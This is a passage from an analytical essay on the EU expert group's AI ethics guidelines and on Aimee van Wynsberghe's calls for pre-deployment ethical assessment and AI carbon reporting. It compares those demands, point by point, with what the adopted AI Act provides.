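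Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, had commented on the draft and had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use in the final version. The day after publication, he wrote on his blog that he shared Metzinger's disappointment. He quoted Metzinger's verdict that the substance on long-term risks had been "destroyed", but also his praise for basing the guidelines on European fundamental values. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a member of the group, sounded more content, noting that many people in AI ethics had welcomed the guidelines.

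Metzinger himself told Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but this is a weak reason for cutting them because the draft's argument depended on how bad the harm could be. A better reason is that the guidelines were for practitioners. A company checking its hiring software can do little about machine consciousness, whereas governments can fund research and monitor developments. That would justify addressing the warning to governments, but not reducing it to a footnote.

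Floridi and Dignum, both academics, reportedly threatened to walk out, the same threat that Metzinger attributes to industry in the dispute over red lines. Because the group tried to decide by consensus, members who were prepared to leave could have a great deal of influence over the text, whoever employed them.

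## What has van Wynsberghe asked of European regulation, and does the AI Act provide it?

Van Wynsberghe's two main demands of European law are that organisations should assess the ethical issues of an AI system before they deploy it, and that companies should have to disclose their AI's environmental impact. The AI Act provides a fair part of the assessment she wanted, but little of the environmental disclosure.

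### An ethical assessment before deployment

In 2020, while still a member of the expert group, van Wynsberghe completed a study for the European Parliament on how to get from AI ethics to policy and legislation. The Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) requested the study after its chair, Eva Kaili, proposed it. Kritikos (2020) explains in *Artificial intelligence*, a summary for the Parliament, that the study builds on the guidelines and tries to turn their principles into design requirements and concrete recommendations.

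Van Wynsberghe treats AI as a social experiment because society is already using it but still has much to learn about it. If a city council introduces software that flags possible benefit fraud, the developers can measure its accuracy on old cases, but not how officials will react to its warnings or what will happen to a family whose payments stop because of a false alarm. The residents are in effect experimental subjects, usually without their consent. Researchers who test a drug on people have to protect them, admit what they don't yet know and watch for side effects. The study sets similar conditions for AI: ethical constraints from the start, an assessment of the limits of what anyone can know about the system, and constant monitoring.

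For the council, an ethical technology assessment and the measures around it would run roughly as follows:

1. The council demonstrates clear goals for the software.
2. The supplier obtains a data hygiene certificate, which would presumably confirm that its data are of suitable quality and that it acquired them properly.
3. Assessors look for ethical issues in the software and in the way officials will use it. They might find that nobody can explain its warnings, or that making it more accurate overall would make it less fair to one group.
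4. The council or the supplier responds to these findings in an accountability report, and logs its ethical decisions before anyone switches the software on.
5. The council keeps monitoring the software in use.

The main advantage over ALTAI, where a company can quietly drop questions, is that there is a written record. A council that wrote down in March that its software produced too many false alarms about single parents could not claim in October that nobody knew. But a record alone does not prevent harm, because the council could document the problem and go ahead anyway unless someone else had the power to stop it.

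The proposals are for public bodies and for companies that build AI for public use. STOA's *Artificial intelligence* (2020) justifies this scope on the grounds that public services need a high standard of transparency, respect for democratic values, and legitimacy. The proposals would therefore not cover a private employer that ranks job applicants.

Kritikos reports that van Wynsberghe herself raised several concerns about it. She asked who should do the assessing and what part ethicists should play. A supplier that assesses its own product has an interest in the result, while an outside ethicist may not understand the software well enough. She also questioned whether small and medium-sized firms could afford the process, and whether one procedure would suit all sectors.

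### Carbon as a reason not to use AI

In *Sustainable AI*, van Wynsberghe (2021) called for a "third wave" of AI ethics about the environment, following a first about superintelligence and a second about problems such as bias and unexplainable decisions. She distinguished "AI for sustainability", the use of AI for environmental ends, from "the sustainability of AI", which concerns the environmental effects of making and using AI. She argued that nobody should promote AI for the climate without also examining the environmental effects of the AI itself.

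Her demands went well beyond the guidelines, which only encouraged organisations to choose less harmful options. She wanted to require companies and public institutions to report the carbon emissions of all AI training and tuning. Developers would have to use tools such as Carbontracker, which predicts the emissions of a training run, and stop the run if its emissions exceeded the prediction. Governments would set up taskforces on sustainable AI and direct funding to small firms working on it. Institutions such as the European Commission would create a "proportionality framework" for judging whether a task justifies the environmental harm of training or tuning a model for it.

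Van Wynsberghe gave recruitment as her example of a task that does not justify the environmental harm of a large language model. She suggested that policymakers should not permit tuning a model to select new employees or to predict which employees are about to quit, arguing that this application was menial as well as ethically problematic.

She took her main figure from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, who estimated that developing one language model could emit over 600,000 lb (about 280 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, roughly what five cars emit over their lifetimes. She also cited an estimate of 96 tonnes for AlphaGo Zero, Google's program for the board game Go, and asked whether an algorithm that plays games was worth it.

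### Does the argument survive better figures?

The 600,000 lb figure was an estimate of the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out thousands of designs to find a good one, not from training a model once. In April 2021, two months after van Wynsberghe's paper appeared, David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, published a correction in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Google had run the search, and they put its emissions at 3.2 tonnes, so the earlier estimate was about 88 times too high. Strubell's team had assumed less efficient hardware and data centres than Google used, and had not realised that Google had searched with a small version of the model.

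Larger models soon exceeded van Wynsberghe's figure. Patterson and his colleagues estimated that a single training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had emitted 552 tonnes, about twice as much. In July 2025 the French company Mistral reported 20,400 tonnes for its model Large 2, although this covers 18 months of use as well as training. Owuor (2026), in *Regulating the Environmental Impact of AI in the European Union*, gives a projection that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 for AI and other purposes, about as much as Japan used in 2025.

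The correction strengthens the case for compulsory reports. Strubell's team got the number wrong because, as outsiders, they had to guess what hardware and methods Google had used. They wouldn't have needed to guess if Google had been required to publish its energy use.

The argument about recruitment does not hold in its original form. Van Wynsberghe read the 2019 study as showing that tuning a model, by which she meant refining or repurposing it, uses more energy than training it. But the energy-intensive "tuning" in that study meant training a model repeatedly to find the best settings. Adapting a finished model to a new task usually takes a small fraction of the energy of the original training.

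Using the model also produces few emissions. Mistral estimated that generating an answer of about a page emits 1.14 grams. At that rate, assessing 800 job applicants would produce just under a kilogram, about as much as driving a petrol car a few kilometres. Long CVs would increase this, and the employer should arguably count a share of the emissions from training, but the total would still be too small to justify a ban on environmental grounds. The better objections to such software concern bias and redress, which van Wynsberghe mentions only in passing here. A proportionality test makes more sense for the decision to train a very large model, although she does not explain how to weigh a model's benefits against its emissions.

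### Mandatory measurement first

In the summer of 2022, the Parliament and member states were still discussing the draft AI Act. In AlgorithmWatch's interview *Stuck in an Unsustainable Infrastructure* (2022), van Wynsberghe said the draft was "not doing anything at all really" on sustainability. Her biggest problem was that it did not count ecological risks among the risks that require an assessment.

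She did not expect large technology companies to disclose their environmental impact voluntarily, because they have to make money for their shareholders. She said companies had set up AI ethics boards as a strategic decision to look responsible. This comes close to the charge of ethics washing, but she was talking about companies' own boards, not the expert group.

She now wanted the law to cover more than carbon. In her view, companies should also have to look into the conditions in which people mine minerals for their hardware, and she described data centres' water use and the electronic waste that ends up in Asia. She was more cautious about limits than in 2021. She could imagine a cap on carbon, or on the number of processors and hours used for training, but thought any such demand would be an uneducated guess without data on electricity and water. She therefore put mandatory measurement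 first.

She still saw a need to hurry because of what she called carbon lock-in. Once hospitals, banks and governments have built their services around energy-intensive AI, they will find it hard to stop using it, even if they learn that it is unsustainable.

She has also criticised her own field. In *Challenging AI for Sustainability*, Falk and van Wynsberghe (2023) searched two databases and found that publications on AI and sustainability had risen from about 200 in 2017 to almost 2,000 in 2022. Many used the word "sustainability" so loosely that it meant little. Falk and van Wynsberghe would reserve the label "AI for Sustainability" for systems that do something towards an environmental goal and whose developers have examined the system's own footprint. A program that only forecasts floods would not qualify. Excluding it seems too strict, since a good forecast can save lives even if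 a person has to act on it. But the condition about footprints would stop a government from calling every climate-related AI project green.

Her later work puts more emphasis on the people AI harms. The University of Bonn's list of her interviews includes one from October 2024 entitled "Widening the view of AI from the margins". In the 2025 chapter *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe write that miners and people who live beside mountains of electronic waste are "voiceless" in the debate about AI. They also argue that dependence on a few companies is a form of lock-in, and give the example of a developer in Argentina whose reliance on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud limits her choices.

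In the chapter, Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe are kinder to the expert group than to the technology industry. They say the group's guidelines illustrate a growing awareness in the EU of AI's environmental impact, but as former members they are not independent judges of its work. They discuss the Act only as a proposal, to which the Parliament had suggested adding environmental transparency requirements in early 2023, and do not assess the final law.

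### What the adopted Act provides

| What she asked for | What the AI Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical assessment before deployment (2020) | Fundamental rights impact assessment for some high-risk uses | Partly met |
| Data hygiene certificate (2020) | Data quality rules for high-risk systems, but no such certificate | Partly met |
| Accountability report (2020) | Notice to the authorities; public summary from public bodies | Partly met |
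| Carbon reports for all training and tuning (2021) | Energy records for general-purpose models | Partly met |
| Proportionality framework (2021) | Nothing | Unmet |
| Duty to stop training that exceeds its predicted cost (2021) | Nothing | Unmet |
| Ecological harm as a risk requiring assessment (2022) | Voluntary codes of conduct | Unmet |
| Checks on mineral supply chains (2022) | Nothing | Unmet |

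Article 27 is the part of the Act that comes closest to her 2020 study. Before using most kinds of high-risk AI, a public body or a private provider of public services has to describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The same applies to companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. All these organisations have to notify the authorities of the results, and public bodies generally have to enter a summary in an EU database. Van Wynsberghe asked who should do the assessing. The Act gives the job to the organisation that uses the system, which is the cheapest option but not the most independent one. Most private employers are exempt, even though hiring software counts as high-risk.

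The guidelines appear in recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which does not create obligations. The recital lists all seven requirements, including societal and environmental well-being, but describes them as non-binding principles. It encourages developers to take them into account and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct. Under Article 95, these codes may include commitments to assess and reduce a system's environmental impact. The codes are voluntary, so companies are in much the same position on this point as they were under the guidelines in 2019.

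The AI Act's firmest environmental duty applies to providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since August 2025, they have had to document each new model's energy consumption, which they can estimate from the computing resources used if they don't know it.

This is less than the carbon report van Wynsberghe wanted. Providers must give the figure to regulators on request but need not publish it. The figure also measures energy use rather than emissions, which depend on the power source. A megawatt-hour from coal causes close to a tonne of carbon dioxide, while one from wind causes very little. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Most tuning is not covered either, because under the Commission's guidance a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only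 if it uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

The Act also provides for voluntary technical standards on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. By August 2028 the Commission must review progress on the standards for general-purpose models and consider whether binding measures are necessary.

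The AI Act does not resolve van Wynsberghe's main complaint of 2022. It classes systems as high-risk based on the danger to health, safety or fundamental rights, not on their energy use. Providers of high-risk systems must report incidents that seriously harm the environment, which would cover a chemical spill caused by faulty control software but not the ordinary emissions of a data centre. The Parliament came closer to her position in June 2023 by proposing that the impact assessment include foreseeable harm to the environment, but the final Act left this out.

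Other critics have reached similar conclusions. Staigvilas recounts that AlgorithmWatch sharply criticised the Act during the final negotiations for missing an opportunity on sustainability. Le Goff's *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) finds significant gaps in the Act and also examines the EU's rules on corporate reporting and data centres. Those rules fill part of the gap, since operators of larger data centres must report their energy and water use. But they report totals for the whole site, so the figures do not show how much a particular model used.

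Van Wynsberghe wanted the Act to treat ecological harm as a risk in its own right. *The AI Act and its green blind spots* (2026) calls the Act's environmental obligations modest and often voluntary, but proposes to leave its risk categories unchanged and build life-cycle assessment and monitoring into shared standards instead. That would be politically easier because legislators would not have to reopen the central part of the Act, but standards bind only companies that choose or are obliged to follow them.

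In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the Act. They would postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. This would also delay the assessment that most resembles van Wynsberghe's. The proposal contained no new environmental duties, so it would not meet any of her remaining demands.

### Would stricter duties hold back innovation?

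Critics of her demands usually argue that every new duty takes time and money, and that small European firms have less of both to spare than Google or Microsoft. The Commission based its amendments on similar concerns about the burden on companies. A European limit on training could also push companies to train their models elsewhere, with no benefit to the climate.

Van Wynsberghe told AlgorithmWatch that she had often heard the complaint about innovation. She replied that she wanted good innovation, and that people had once thought AI itself was not feasible. She said that if companies could not build AI sustainably, they should not build it at all. Her reply explains her priorities more than it addresses cost, since something feasible can still be too expensive for a small firm.

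The Parliament's researchers offered an economic reply in *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Evas, 2020), arguing that common EU legislation on AI ethics could boost the internal market and give Europe a strategic advantage. But this argument supports having one set of rules instead of 27, whether those rules are strict or lenient.

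Van Wynsberghe's demands differ greatly in cost. Measuring energy is fairly cheap for a company that trains large models, because it already pays for the electricity or computing time, and free tools can estimate the emissions. A reporting duty can also apply to every model sold in Europe, as the Act's energy documentation does, so a company can't avoid it by training abroad. A small firm that spends a few hours adapting an existing model has less to report and more reason to resent the paperwork, so a minimum threshold would be sensible, even though van Wynsberghe asked for reports on all tuning. A cap would be much more expensive, since it could prevent a company from building a model at all.
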